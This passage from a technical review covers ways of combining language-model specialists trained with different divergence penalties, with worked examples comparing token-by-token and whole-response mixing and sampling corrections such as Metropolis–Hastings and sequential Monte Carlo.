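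With reverse KL at β = 0.05, the first specialist assigns a probability of about 0.000045 to the answer with reward ½ and 0.000000002 to the one with reward 0. The second specialist does the same, so the geometric mixture puts almost all its probability on the right answer. This works in theory, but it relies on the tiny probabilities being accurate.

A general impossibility theorem applies when f is not a barrier function. For any algorithm that uses only the specialists, the reference model and the weights, there are rewards for which another model does better by an arbitrarily large margin, both in average reward and in score after the penalty. The theorem covers both MOD and parameter merging. In the proof, each of two specialists always gives one fixed answer, and the good compromise is whichever other answer the algorithm makes least likely.

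The proof treats the algorithm's output as a single answer when it compares penalties, but the conclusion also holds for algorithms that spread probability over several answers. Without a barrier, the penalty on a finite set of answers is bounded, so larger rewards can outweigh any difference in penalty. The theorem doesn't apply to a decoder that can query the reward functions, because that decoder doesn't need to recover anything from the specialists.

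### Testing four penalties

The safety alignment experiment, described earlier for reverse KL, also covers Jensen–Shannon divergence and α-divergences with α = 0.3 and 0.5. For each penalty, Shi and colleagues used f-DPO to train a pair of specialists on the same two sets of judgements. Reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness on 200 prompts. MOD's frontier was generally above that of parameter merging for all four penalties. The retraining baseline, MODPO, works only with reverse KL, so MOD could not be compared with it for the other three.

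The HelpSteer experiment with undertrained specialists gives numbers for the same four penalties, again at equal weights and averaged over the five attributes.

| Penalty in training | MOD | Merging | Best single specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 59.5 | 57.8 | 59.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 59.4 | 57.6 | 58.5 |
| α = 0.3 | 56.0 | 54.4 | 57.2 |
| α = 0.5 | 56.4 | 51.7 | 56.9 |

MOD beats merging in every row, but it beats the best specialist only in the first two, which both use the geometric rule. The Jensen–Shannon row is one of these, so it doesn't test the Jensen–Shannon formula. In the two α rows, which use the simplified power means, the best specialist beats MOD. At α = 0.3, merging also scores slightly higher than MOD on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, so MOD's advantage over merging comes entirely from complexity and verbosity.

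The weaker results may come from the simplified rules or from the α specialists, which also score lower than the others on their own. To separate these explanations, Shi and colleagues would need to decode the α specialists with the geometric rule and see whether the scores improve, but they don't report this comparison. The results give no practical reason to prefer another penalty for specialists that will be combined, since reverse KL has the highest MOD score and the simplest rule.

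A second possible test is ambiguous. Hamidieh and colleagues use MOD as a baseline for PoEM, their method for predicting the outcome of reinforcement learning. In a figure caption, they describe this baseline as combining the specialists "under a forward-KL rule". But their stated training objective has a reverse KL penalty, and elsewhere in the paper they describe MOD's rule as the same as PoEM's for reverse KL and weights that sum to 1.

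If the caption is accurate, the baseline combined the specialists with a harmonic mean when the geometric mean is correct for them. In the example with three answers, this mistake changes the equal-weight result from (0.378, 0.320, 0.302) to (0.407, 0.315, 0.278), which is a small loss for one choice. If the caption is wrong, the baseline was ordinary MOD, which is PoEM without its adjustment of the distance from the reference model. The paper doesn't make clear which rule the baseline used, so its comparison is weak evidence about MOD with the correct rule.

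### Pools based on generalised means

Harmonic, geometric and arithmetic means also appear together in work on ensembles, where several models do the same task. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, consider every pool of the form

P(y) ∝ ( Σ_i w_i Q_i(y)^τ )^(1/τ)

where τ = −1 gives the harmonic mean, τ = 1 gives the plain average, and the limit at τ = 0 is the geometric mean. They prove that each of these pools minimises a weighted sum of α-divergences from the pool to the models. For τ ≤ 0, one model's zero rules out a response. For τ > 0, a response keeps some probability as long as any model gives it some.

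Their formulas look like the simplified scores above, but they answer a different question. A pool has no reward and no reference model, and its divergence measures how far the compromise lies from each model. In training, the divergence measures how far one specialist moved from the reference model. As a result, the same divergence can lead to different rules:

| Rule | Middle outcome in the weather example | As a pool, it minimises | As a combination rule, it fits specialists trained with |
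|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 0.99 | Chi-squared | Forward KL, with Z left out |
| Geometric mean | 0.89 | Reverse KL | Reverse KL |
| Plain average | 0.40 | Forward KL | Chi-squared, if no probability is zero |

The average that goes with forward KL in one paper goes with chi-squared in the other, and vice versa. The plain average fits specialists trained with a chi-squared penalty because f′(x) = 2(x − 1) is linear, so averaging the transformed ratios is the same as averaging the probabilities. The result already sums to 1 and needs no normalizing constant Z. The two papers also define α differently, so α = 0.5 gives a power of −0.5 in Shi et al. and +0.5 in Chan et al.

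Reverse KL gives the same rule both ways because of the gap identity, in which the shortfall of a model μ on specialist i's objective is itself a KL divergence, the quantity that a pool minimises. For another f, the shortfall is

β Σ_y π_ref(y) [ f(x) − f(x_i) − f′(x_i)(x − x_i) ]

where x = μ(y)/π_ref(y) and x_i = π_i(y)/π_ref(y). This usually depends on the reference model, which a pool doesn't contain. The dependence disappears only if the second derivative of f is proportional to 1/x, and x log x is the only such function, apart from a constant factor and terms that don't affect the divergence.

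Chan and colleagues ran experiments combining different prompts for one model and models from different families, and found that the product and similar rules consistently beat probability averaging. Like the simulations of forecast pooling, these experiments cover the case where all the models are meant to give the same correct answer.

### Combining penalties instead of models

Another recent method also uses a weighted sum of divergences, but it applies them all to a single model. Ji, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex*, published in September, choose the next-token distribution q by maximising

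Σ_v q(v) s(v) − λ Σ_i α_i Ω_i(q)

where s(v) is the model's logit for token v, and each Ω_i is a regulariser, a term that penalises some property of q. The weights α_i are non-negative and sum to 1, which makes the formula look like a user's choice of objectives. But MOD has several rewards and one kind of penalty, while here there is one score and several penalties. No specialists are involved, and the method needs no reward models or extra training.

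The CompoSimplex software library offers KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences from the model's own distribution, negative entropy to encourage spread, and two terms for generating several responses at once. The last two build on 1 − (1 − q(v))^K, the probability of drawing token v at least once in K tries. For K = 10, raising a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.5 raises its chance of being drawn at least once from 0.65 to 0.999. Further increases add almost nothing, so the term shifts probability towards other promising tokens.

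A single regulariser can give a closed-form solution. Negative entropy alone gives the softmax of s/λ, which is temperature sampling. A KL penalty alone, measured from the model's own softmax, gives the softmax of s(1 + 1/λ), a sharper version of the same distribution. Combinations of regularisers usually have no closed form. In those cases the library starts from the model's distribution, repeatedly multiplies each probability by an exponential of the objective's gradient, and renormalises. For the built-in terms, these updates need no further runs of the language model.

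Ji and colleagues tested these decoders on four models. They report that combining objectives achieves trade-offs that single objectives don't, among the quality of one response, the quality of a set of responses, and diversity. The decoders draw on one model's existing abilities, so the results don't show how to balance helpfulness against harmlessness.

The two approaches can coincide, however, because the library accepts any regulariser whose gradient it can compute. If each Ω_i were the KL divergence from q to a different specialist's next-token distribution, and the score term were zero, the best q would be the specialists' geometric mixture at that step. Keeping the score term would multiply that mixture by exp(s(v)/λ), adding another model's preferences.

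## Mixing token by token versus mixing whole responses

A decoder that mixes the specialists at every token generally does not sample from the sequence-level mixture, which is the geometric mixture over complete responses that is optimal for a weighted reward. This is true even if every specialist is exact and they all share one reference model and one β.

### A two-token example

Kurennoy and colleagues show the difference with two-token responses. The first token is "Possibly" or "Definitely" and the second is "yes" or "no" (the words are only labels for the paper's numbers). The reference model gives each of the four responses a probability of 0.25, and β = 1. Specialist 1 trained on a reward of 1.10 for "Definitely yes", −1.10 for "Definitely no" and 0 for both responses that start with "Possibly". Specialist 2 trained on the opposite reward.

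| Response | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 | Token-by-token decoder | Optimum for equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly yes | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| Possibly no | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| Definitely yes | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| Definitely no | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |

Both specialists start with "Definitely" 5/8 of the time, so the token-by-token decoder does too. After "Definitely", specialist 1 gives "yes" probability 0.9 and specialist 2 gives "no" probability 0.9, so their equal mixture is 50/50. But the average of the two rewards is 0 for all four responses, so the optimum is the reference model, which starts with "Definitely" half of the time. Taking the geometric mean of the specialists' probabilities for whole responses gives this optimum, because √(0.1875 × 0.1875) and √(0.5625 × 0.0625) are both 0.1875, so all four responses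 get equal weight.

Starting with "Definitely" helps a specialist only if that specialist also picks the next token, and in the mixture neither specialist does. The decoder's distribution has a KL divergence of 0.032 from the optimum, and its score on the penalised objective is 0.032 below the optimum's. Its average reward is still 0, so the whole loss comes from the penalty.

### The local-normaliser identity

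A decoder can measure this error while it generates. Let h_t be the prompt and the response up to step t, and z(h_t) the local normaliser at that step. The decoder's probability for the next token is Π_i π_i(y_t | h_t)^(w_i) / z(h_t). Multiplying these over all the steps gives its probability for a complete response:

q(y) = Π_i π_i(y)^(w_i) / ρ(y), where ρ(y) = Π_t z(h_t)

The sequence-level mixture p is the numerator divided by its own sum Z over all responses, so

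p(y) = q(y) ρ(y) / Z

and Z is the average of ρ over responses that the decoder generates. In the example, ρ is 1 for the responses with "Possibly" and 2 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6 for those with "Definitely". The average is 3/8 × 1 + 5/8 × 0.6 = 0.75, and the identity turns 0.1875 into 0.1875 × 1/0.75 = 0.25 and 0.3125 into 0.3125 × 0.6/0.75 = 0.25.

As in any logarithmic pool, −log z measures how much the specialists disagree at each step, so −log ρ is their total disagreement over the response. The decoder gives too much probability to responses that accumulate more disagreement than usual. It matches the whole-response mixture exactly only if ρ is the same for every response.

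Recording ρ takes slightly more care than decoding. The softmax denominator of the combined logits is not z, because adding a constant to one specialist's logits changes that denominator but not the specialist's distribution. To get log z, the decoder subtracts the weighted logarithms of the specialists' own softmax denominators from the logarithm of the combined one. If the decoder also cuts off unlikely tokens after mixing, as is common, it can no longer produce some responses that belong to the target, and reweighting cannot recover them.

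### Soft values and future disagreement

To choose the first token correctly, the decoder would have to know how much the specialists will disagree afterwards. For a text so far h, define the soft value of reward i as

V_i(h) = β log E[exp(R_i/β)]

where the average runs over the ways in which the reference model could complete h. For a finished response this is the reward itself. For an unfinished one it is the best score, reward minus penalty, that any model could reach from that point on. Before the first token it equals β log Z_i, the score of the exact specialist.

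An exact specialist chooses its next token v in proportion to π_ref(v | h) exp(V_i(hv)/β), where hv is the text with v added. A decoder that mixes exact specialists therefore chooses in proportion to

π_ref(v | h) exp(Σ_i w_i V_i(hv)/β)

while the optimum for the weighted reward uses V_w, the soft value of R_w, in place of the weighted sum of the specialists' values. Hölder's inequality shows which of the two is larger. For non-negative quantities X_i and weights that sum to 1, it states that

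E[Π_i X_i^(w_i)] ≤ Π_i E[X_i]^(w_i)

Setting X_i = exp(R_i/β), taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

V_w(h) ≤ Σ_i w_i V_i(h)

The gap between the two sides is the loss, over the rest of the response, from serving several objectives with one model. It equals −β log F(h), where F(h) is the sum over all continuations of the weighted product of the specialists' probabilities. If the specialists assign the same probabilities to every continuation, F(h) is 1 and there is no gap.

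In the example, V_1 and V_2 are both log(5/3) = 0.511 after "Definitely", since the average of 3 and 1/3 is 5/3. The mixed reward is always 0, so V_w is 0 and the gap of 0.511 equals −log 0.6. Kurennoy and colleagues point out that Hunt and colleagues derived the same correction in 2019 for combining policies in reinforcement learning. A decoder that adds soft values from a separate value model for each reward has the same gap.

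With a negative weight, the inequality can reverse. Suppose the user in the example wants 2R_1 − R_2, which equals 3R_1. The optimum then starts with "Definitely" 93% of the time. The token-by-token decoder misses a large reward because it still starts with "Definitely" only 62.5% of the time. Both specialists give that token the same probability, and the exponents 2 and −1 sum to 1, so mixing leaves the probability unchanged.

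Chan and colleagues found that token-level and whole-string products differ in real text. They gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and generated 200 completions from the token-level product of the two. They then scored each completion under that product and under the product of the whole string's probabilities given each prompt. Relative to the whole-string product, the token-level product put too much probability on "a great guy." and too little on "Carl Sagan.". Many completions of either prompt can start with "a", so that token gets a high probability in the token-level product, but few of those completions are likely under both prompts.

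As a check, they scored the same completions under the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The whole-string product had a correlation of 0.958 with these probabilities, while the token-level product had a correlation of 0.090, which is not significantly different from zero. This result comes from one pair of prompts on a small, old model. The test also multiplies the probabilities at full strength, without weights that sum to 1, which penalises openings that have many plausible continuations even when the two prompts agree. If two identical models each spread their probability evenly over ten continuations, the full-strength product gives the ten a total of 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1, but the weighted product gives them 1. The mismatch between token-level and whole-response mixing may therefore be smaller for an ordinary blend of specialists.

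### Correcting the samples

Each response comes with its ρ, so a decoder can generate several candidates and use their ρ values to pick one. The methods below can score a finished candidate without a reward model or another run of the specialists.

Importance resampling draws M responses from the token-by-token decoder and picks one with probability proportional to ρ. In the example with M = 2, suppose the decoder generates one response with "Possibly" and one with "Definitely". Resampling then picks "Possibly" with probability 1/(1 + 0.6) = 0.625.

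Metropolis–Hastings is a general method for sampling from a distribution known only up to a constant. Kurennoy and colleagues study a version for text that Gareev and colleagues proposed in 2024:

1. Generate M responses and take the first as the current one.
2. Compare the next response with the current one. If its ρ is higher, switch to it. If not, switch with probability equal to its ρ divided by the current ρ.
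3. Repeat until the candidates run out, and return the current response.

The unknown constant Z cancels in the ratio. In the example, the method always moves from "Definitely" to "Possibly" and makes the reverse move with probability 0.6. The table shows how often each method returns a response with "Definitely", which should happen half the time.

| Candidates | Importance resampling | Metropolis–Hastings | Always the highest ρ |
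|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.566 | 0.531 | 0.391 |
| 3 | 0.545 | 0.508 | 0.244 |

Always taking the candidate with the highest ρ overshoots, and the result gets worse with more candidates, because the ρ values are meant for reweighting the decoder's distribution, not for ranking responses by quality.

Sequential Monte Carlo intervenes before the responses are finished:

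1. Start M partial responses, called particles, with equal weights.
2. At each step, multiply each particle's weight by its local normaliser and extend it by one token from the decoder.
3. When the weights have become too uneven, draw M new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights, with repeats allowed, and make the weights equal again.
4. When all the particles have ended, pick one in proportion to its weight.

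A common measure of how uneven the weights are is the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It is M when the weights are equal and 1 when one particle has all the weight, and a common rule is to redraw when it falls below M/2. Redrawing avoids using computation to finish responses that already have a tiny ρ. Chan and colleagues use this method for their ensembles, and it converges to the whole-string product as the number of particles grows. They report that more particles can also improve the ensemble's performance on its tasks.

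A fourth option is to improve the proposals. If some function estimates the future agreement F for each candidate token, the decoder can multiply each next-token score by that estimate and adjust the recorded weights so that the identity still holds. A bad estimate makes the proposals worse, although Metropolis–Hastings still moves them towards the target.

### Guarantees and limits

The table above reflects a general result. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that, for any number of candidates and every f-divergence, the output of Metropolis–Hastings is at least as close to the sequence-level mixture as the output of importance resampling. For KL divergence in either direction, Metropolis–Hastings is strictly closer when there are two or more candidates and the decoder is not already exact.

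The proof assigns every candidate a random number U between 0 and 1. Picking the candidate with the smallest U/ρ gives the same distribution as Metropolis–Hastings, and picking the one with the smallest −log(1 − U)/ρ gives the same distribution as importance resampling. When the two rules pick different candidates, the Metropolis–Hastings pick always has the higher ρ. Both methods return high-ρ responses too rarely, so Metropolis–Hastings, which returns them more often, is closer to the target. The U/ρ rule also makes it easy to split the work between two machines, since each can keep its best candidate with its U/ρ, and the candidate with the smaller value is the final pick.

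The number of candidates must be fixed in advance, because a rule that decides when to stop by looking at the candidates can end up further from the target than the uncorrected decoder.

The error is small when the specialists are close to each other. If their log-probabilities differ from those of a common model by about δ, the disagreement at each step is of order δ². The decoder's KL divergence from the optimum depends on the variance of the accumulated disagreement across responses, so it is of order δ⁴. In the two-token example, each specialist gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.9. If that probability were 0.73, the decoder would start with "Definitely" 53% of the time, and its divergence would fall from 0.032 to 0.0018.

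| Method | KL divergence from the target for small δ |
|---|---|
| Token-by-token decoder | C δ⁴ |
| Importance resampling, M candidates | (C/M²) δ⁴ |
| Metropolis–Hastings, M candidates | C_M δ^(4M) |

With two candidates, Metropolis–Hastings has an error of order δ⁸, while resampling divides the leading term by four. This favours specialists trained under a strong penalty. However, the constants depend on response length, and the expansion does not describe long responses at a fixed δ.

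Every selection rule is limited on long responses, because it can only return a response that the decoder has generated, and small biases at many tokens can make typical responses of the target very rare among the candidates. Kurennoy and colleagues illustrate this by joining N independent copies of the two-token example into one response. The number of candidates then has to grow like exp(0.032N) to make real progress, which is about 25 for 100 copies and about 16,000 for 300. With that many candidates, the total variation distance from the target (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event) still stays near one half as N grows, even for the best possible rule with exact knowledge of both distributions.

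In the joined example, a decoder that looks one token ahead and multiplies in the next local normaliser samples exactly, with compute that grows only linearly with N. The exponential growth therefore comes from writing complete responses before choosing among them, not from length alone. Real responses are harder because disagreement may show up hundreds of tokens later.

The recorded ρ values also give a lower bound on the improvement over the uncorrected decoder, for both Metropolis–Hastings and resampling. The bound is the expected difference between the logarithm of a candidate pool's average ρ and the pool's average log ρ, multiplied by β if the specialists are exact. With two candidates in the example, the bound is 0.015 and the actual gain of Metropolis–Hastings is 0.030. There is no similar guarantee about the remaining distance to the target, because a pool of samples cannot rule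 out a group of responses that the decoder rarely generates but that holds much of the target's probability.

### Measurements on models

Kurennoy and colleagues first tested the methods on artificial policies with a vocabulary of four tokens, where they could list every response. Each setting combines three random policies. "Peaked" policies concentrate their probability on a few tokens. The table gives the average KL divergence from the target after Metropolis–Hastings. One candidate means no correction.

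| Setting | 1 candidate | 2 candidates | 3 candidates | 9 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens | 0.154 | 0.022 | 0.0055 | below 0.0001 |
| 6 tokens, peaked | 0.603 | 0.181 | 0.084 | 0.0089 |
| 6 tokens, flat | 0.034 | 0.0017 | 0.0002 | below 0.0001 |
| 3 tokens | 0.042 | 0.0024 | 0.0003 | below 0.0001 |
| 10 tokens | 0.270 | 0.060 | 0.023 | 0.0008 |

Most of the gain from adding candidates comes from the second one. In three of the five settings, Metropolis–Hastings with 9 candidates was closer to the target than importance resampling with 51. In a separate comparison at equal compute, Metropolis–Hastings had lower estimated error than sequential Monte Carlo and a third family of samplers on 17 of 23 problems. Sequential Monte Carlo did better on one peaked problem.

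The experiment with trained models used DPO to make two adapters of Gemma-4-E2B-it, one for accuracy and one for brevity, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. It covered all continuations of up to four tokens, restricted to the eight most likely tokens at each step. Halfway through a solution and at equal weights, the token-by-token decoder had a divergence of only 0.0013 from the target. Metropolis–Hastings with two candidates removed 96.8% of this divergence, and resampling removed 76.0%.

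The divergence is far larger over whole solutions. The samplers' exact probabilities can't be computed there, but the lower bound can. With 17 candidates on the 1,319 test questions, the correction improved agreement with the specialists by at least 0.74, 1.64 and 1.33 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) at accuracy weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The uncorrected decoder's divergence from the sequence-level mixture was therefore at least that large.

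The corrected solutions were also more accurate and shorter. With three candidates, accuracy rose by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points and length fell by 11 to 26 tokens. With 17 candidates, accuracy rose by 1.1 to 1.3 points and length fell by 16 to 42 tokens. The correction tends to favour short responses because no local normaliser exceeds 1 here, so an extra token can lower ρ but never raise it. It is less clear why accuracy rises.

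Metropolis–Hastings' proven advantage over importance resampling hardly shows up in these results. The two methods differed by at most 0.14 points of accuracy, which is within the noise. Taking a majority vote among the same 17 answers is the better choice for users who care mainly about correct answers. It was 1.2 to 1.6 points more accurate than Metropolis–Hastings, though its solutions were 12 to 36 tokens longer.

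The second task used the HH-RLHF conversations, with one adapter for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The guaranteed gains in agreement were smaller, at 0.063, 0.280 and 0.158 nats. Metropolis–Hastings with 17 candidates lowered the helpfulness score by 0.08 to 0.11 and raised the harmlessness score by 0.04 to 0.09. The weighted score fell at helpfulness weights of 0.5 and 0.75, even though the correction moves the output towards the theoretical optimum. At 0.25, the change was too small to tell whether the score rose or fell. The theory guarantees an increase only in reward minus penalty, so someone who judges blends by reward alone would see a loss at the two higher weights.

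### Whether the difference matters

Hamidieh and colleagues tested whether the token-level approximation limits how well they can predict the results of reinforcement learning. They used three combined rewards, made from 2, 4 and 8 of their programmatic rewards. For each of 16 prompts, they sampled 64 responses of up to 96 tokens from the token-level mixture and weighted each response by the product of its local normalisers, which turns the sample into one from the sequence-level mixture. They did this once with the specialists' original log-ratios and once with the factor that restores the log-ratios' typical size. They then checked which mixture was closer to a model trained on the same combined reward. The last two columns give the distance from the trained model as a share of the reference model's distance from it.

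| Rewards combined | Factor on the log-ratios | KL between the two mixtures (nats) | Change in reward | Distance, token-level | Distance, sequence-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.62 | +0.02 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.48 | +0.02 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.59 | −0.03 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 2.72 | −0.03 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

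The reward, measured in standard deviations, hardly changes. The sequence-level mixture is further from the trained model in all six settings, and statistically significantly so in five. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that normalising at every token is not what limits their method on these models.

The test is small, and the weights are uneven in the harder settings. With eight rewards and a factor of 2, the effective sample size is 11% of the samples, or about seven responses per prompt. The sequence-level mixture still does worse every time, and its disadvantage mostly grows with the number of rewards.

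The two groups agree on the size of the difference between the mixtures, which is one or two nats per response in many of their settings, but they compare the mixtures with different things. Kurennoy and colleagues measure the distance to the product of the specialists, where the correction must help. Hamidieh and colleagues measure the distance to a model trained with 28 steps of reinforcement learning, which need not be close to the theoretical optimum. The specialists also contain training noise. The correction treats every later difference between them as a real conflict between rewards, so it may steer away from a good opening because of an error 50 tokens later.

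Kurennoy and colleagues construct a case in which this happens. Exact specialists for the two rewards would differ strongly after one opening and mildly after the other, but the trained specialists do the reverse. The token-by-token decoder happens to give the same output as it would with exact specialists. Each additional candidate then moves the output towards the wrong opening, which improves agreement with the trained specialists but lowers the score on the intended rewards. The recorded ρ values cannot reveal the problem, because the same models could be exact specialists for some other pair of rewards.

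The penalty strength also matters. At β = 0.1, removing 1.6 nats of divergence raises the penalised objective by only 0.16, and some or all of that gain can come from a lower penalty rather than a higher reward. In the two-token example, all of it did. The reward can therefore stay nearly constant even when the distributions differ greatly. If the penalised objective also stayed the same, that would be a stronger argument against correcting, but Hamidieh and colleagues do not report whether it did.

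Which method works better probably also depends on the kind of reward. Kurennoy and colleagues combined accuracy with brevity, and brevity depends on the whole response. Several of the programmatic rewards, such as the share of modal verbs or of words ending in "-ly", depend on choices spread evenly over the text. Generating two or three extra candidates is easy to try when the objectives involve length or a final answer. Three candidates in a batch added 16% to 20% to the time per request on an H200 processor, although the number of generated tokens roughly triples.

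### Sharpening one model

The difference between adjusting token probabilities and adjusting whole-response probabilities also appears with a single model. Power sampling raises the probability of each complete response to a power α above 1 and renormalises, so that likely responses become more likely. Low-temperature sampling raises each next-token probability to the same power but renormalises at every step, and can favour different answers.

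Suppose a model starts with token A with probability 0.6 and with token B with probability 0.4. After A there are ten equally likely continuations, and after B there is only one. At α = 2, low-temperature sampling starts with A 69% of the time, because 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. Power sampling gives each of the ten responses that start with A a weight of 0.06² = 0.0036, or 0.036 in total, and gives the one that starts with B a weight of 0.16. It therefore starts with B 82% of the time. Here F(A) is 0.1 and F(B) is 1. Since only one model is involved, this difference comes entirely from the spread of the continuations, as in the GPT-2 example.

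Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, describe three existing ways to sample from the sharpened distribution over responses. One uses Metropolis–Hastings, one adds a correction for future continuations to an ordinary decoder, and one uses sequential Monte Carlo. They say such methods can elicit strong reasoning from language models without further training. But they object that a reasoning model's response consists of a long chain of reasoning and a final answer, so sharpening the whole response makes different derivations of the same answer compete. Suppose three derivations with probability 0.2 each lead to the answer 12, and one with probability 0.4 leads to 15. Squaring the probabilities of the complete responses gives 12 a total of 0.12 and 15 a total of 0.16, which favors 15. Adding up the probabilities of the derivations for each answer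 before squaring gives 0.36 for 12 and 0.16 for 15, which favors 12.

Their method sharpens these answer totals. When α is a whole number K, the K-th power of an answer's total probability equals the expected product of the probabilities that K independently sampled chains of reasoning give the answer. The method is therefore a product of K copies of one model, each of which has read a different chain. A decoder samples several groups of K chains and multiplies the next-token probabilities within each group. It then averages over the groups, giving more weight to those that assign a higher probability to the part of the answer already generated.

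The exact next-token rule also contains the counterpart of F, a sum over all the ways to finish the answer. Arzhantsev and colleagues leave out this sum to keep decoding fast, and treat corrections such as Metropolis–Hastings as optional. They tested Qwen models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. Their method beat power sampling while running up to 38 times faster on problems with long reasoning. It had the best results on programming and came close to majority voting on mathematics.

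This is evidence that a token-by-token product can work well without the correction, but the comparison with power sampling changes both the distribution to sample from and the way of sampling. The case is also favourable because the chains of reasoning are already finished when the product starts. Only an answer of a few tokens remains to be written, which leaves little room for later disagreement compared with a program of several hundred tokens.

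## What goes wrong with models trained in practice

The proof that a weighted product of specialists is optimal assumes that each specialist fully maximises its own penalised reward, that all specialists start from the same reference model, and that each penalty strength is known. Models that people train or download rarely meet these assumptions. Some violations only change how far the blend moves from the reference model, while others change the balance between the objectives.

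### Training that stops early

Training runs in practice are short. Hamidieh and colleagues trained their specialists for 28 steps of reinforcement learning on simple text properties, 100 on mathematics, and 232 on learned reward models. Nobody can check how far such a model is from its optimum, because that would require summing over all possible responses.

The effect on a blend depends on whether all the specialists stop equally early. If every specialist's log-ratio is half the size it should be, the geometric mixture is the optimum for a penalty twice as strong, so the user gets the right balance with a weaker effect. If specialist 1's log-ratio is half-size but specialist 2's is full-size, equal weights produce the optimum for ¼R_1 + ½R_2, in which the second objective counts twice as much as the first. A user without the reward functions can't detect this imbalance from the models.

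Shi and colleagues prove a bound on how much a blend can lose in this way. Let p_i be the exact optimum for reward R_i and π_i the model that training actually produced. The bound uses two numbers:

- L is the largest difference between log p_i(y) and log π_i(y) over all specialists, prompts and responses.
- C is an upper limit on KL(π_ref‖π_i) and KL(π_ref‖p_i) for every specialist and prompt.

The mixture of the actual specialists then scores at most

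2 exp(C) L

below the optimum, in units of β. L measures how badly training missed its target on the single worst response. C measures how far the specialists have moved from the reference model, judged on the responses that the reference model would write.

The earlier example with three answers and β = 1 shows how loose the bound is. The exact specialists were (0.385, 0.462, 0.154) and (0.313, 0.188, 0.5). If training stops halfway for both, they are (0.445, 0.377, 0.178) and (0.417, 0.25, 0.333). The largest error is on answer C, where specialist 2 assigns 0.333 instead of 0.5, so L = log 1.5 = 0.405. The larger divergence, from the reference model to the exact specialist 2, makes the bound's C equal to 0.193. The bound is therefore 2 × 1.213 × 0.405 = 0.98. The actual mixture is (0.439, 0.313, 0.248), which scores 0.010 below the optimum, about a hundredth of the bound. Even the untrained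 reference model scores only 0.038 below the optimum, so the bound doesn't rule out a mixture worse than the untrained model.

Shi and colleagues argue that C is a small constant in practice because the penalty and early stopping keep each model close to the reference model. But the penalty limits KL(π_i‖π_ref), while C is an upper bound on the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref‖π_i). Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and a specialist gives one of them a probability of one in a million. The penalised divergence is 0.69, but C is at least 6.2, and exp(C) is about 500.

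A theoretical appendix by Hamidieh and colleagues contains an argument that removes exp(C). Let d(y) be the weighted average of the specialists' errors, log p_i(y) − log π_i(y). The optimum is proportional to the actual mixture times exp(d(y)), so the loss divided by β is

log E[exp(d)] − E[d]

where both averages run over responses that the mixture generates. Since d stays between −L and L, Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, limits this expression to L²/2. In the example that is 0.082. (The argument also repairs a gap in the proof by Shi and colleagues, which multiplies an inequality by a quantity that can be negative.)

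When the errors are small, the loss is approximately β/2 times the variance of d. In the example, this gives 0.0098, almost exactly the true loss. An error that is the same for every response therefore causes no loss, and independent errors in several specialists partly average out. If two equally weighted specialists have independent errors of equal variance, the variance of d is half the variance of either specialist's error.

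The difference between worst-case error and variance matters more for long responses. Suppose a specialist's log-probability is off by about 0.05 at each of 300 tokens, independently and in either direction. The variance of the total error is 300 × 0.05² = 0.75, which gives a loss of about 0.38β. But the worst response, where all the errors have the same sign, is off by 15, so the bound is at least 30β.

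### Different starting points and penalties

Specialists from different developers often start from different reference models. If specialist i started from its own reference model ρ_i, at the same β, the plain weighted product is

Π_i π_i(y)^(w_i) ∝ [Π_i ρ_i(y)^(w_i)] exp(R_w(y)/β)

This is still optimal for the user's reward, but the penalty is measured from a blend of the reference models. Raising the weight on a coding specialist therefore also brings in more of the model it was trained from. This may partly explain why Shi and colleagues got mixed results when they combined a 7B coding model with two 13B chat models.

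Someone who has the starting model ρ_i for each aligned model π_i can choose one model as the base and multiply its probabilities by the ratios (π_i/ρ_i)^(w_i), where w_i is the weight on each aligned model. Shi and colleagues describe this for a large base model and several small specialists that share one small reference model. Their approach extends proxy-tuning, which changes a large model's predictions by the difference between a small model before and after training. It assumes that training would have changed the large model's probabilities by the same factors.

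Combining specialists trained on different prompts may also cause problems. Hamidieh and colleagues kept the prompts fixed within each set of specialists and varied only the reward. They say they have not tested whether specialists trained on different prompts can be combined to predict the result of training on a new set of prompts.

If the penalty strengths are known, unequal values only change the exponents, but some training recipes have no single value to report. In the runs with learned reward models, the PPO recipe of Hamidieh and colleagues started with a penalty coefficient of 0.001 and adjusted it during training to hit a target. Two specialist models trained with the same script can therefore end up with different penalties.

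Reinforcement learning may also use no penalty. The optimal model then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, and the rewards of the other responses can't be recovered, as with the penalties that lack a barrier. In practice, training stops before that happens, so every response keeps some probability and the log-ratios stay finite. The specialist is still optimal for its implicit reward, but that reward depends on when training stopped.

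The only evidence here on specialists trained without a penalty comes from image generation. Hamidieh and colleagues trained 13 specialists from Stable Diffusion, each for one image reward such as saturation or symmetry. They then tried to reconstruct each specialist by combining the other twelve, and recovered more than half of its gain in reward for 9 of the 13. However, they fitted the combination weights to the specialist they were reconstructing, so the test shows that such models can be combined, but not that anyone could find the right weights from the reward alone.

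### Overlapping rewards

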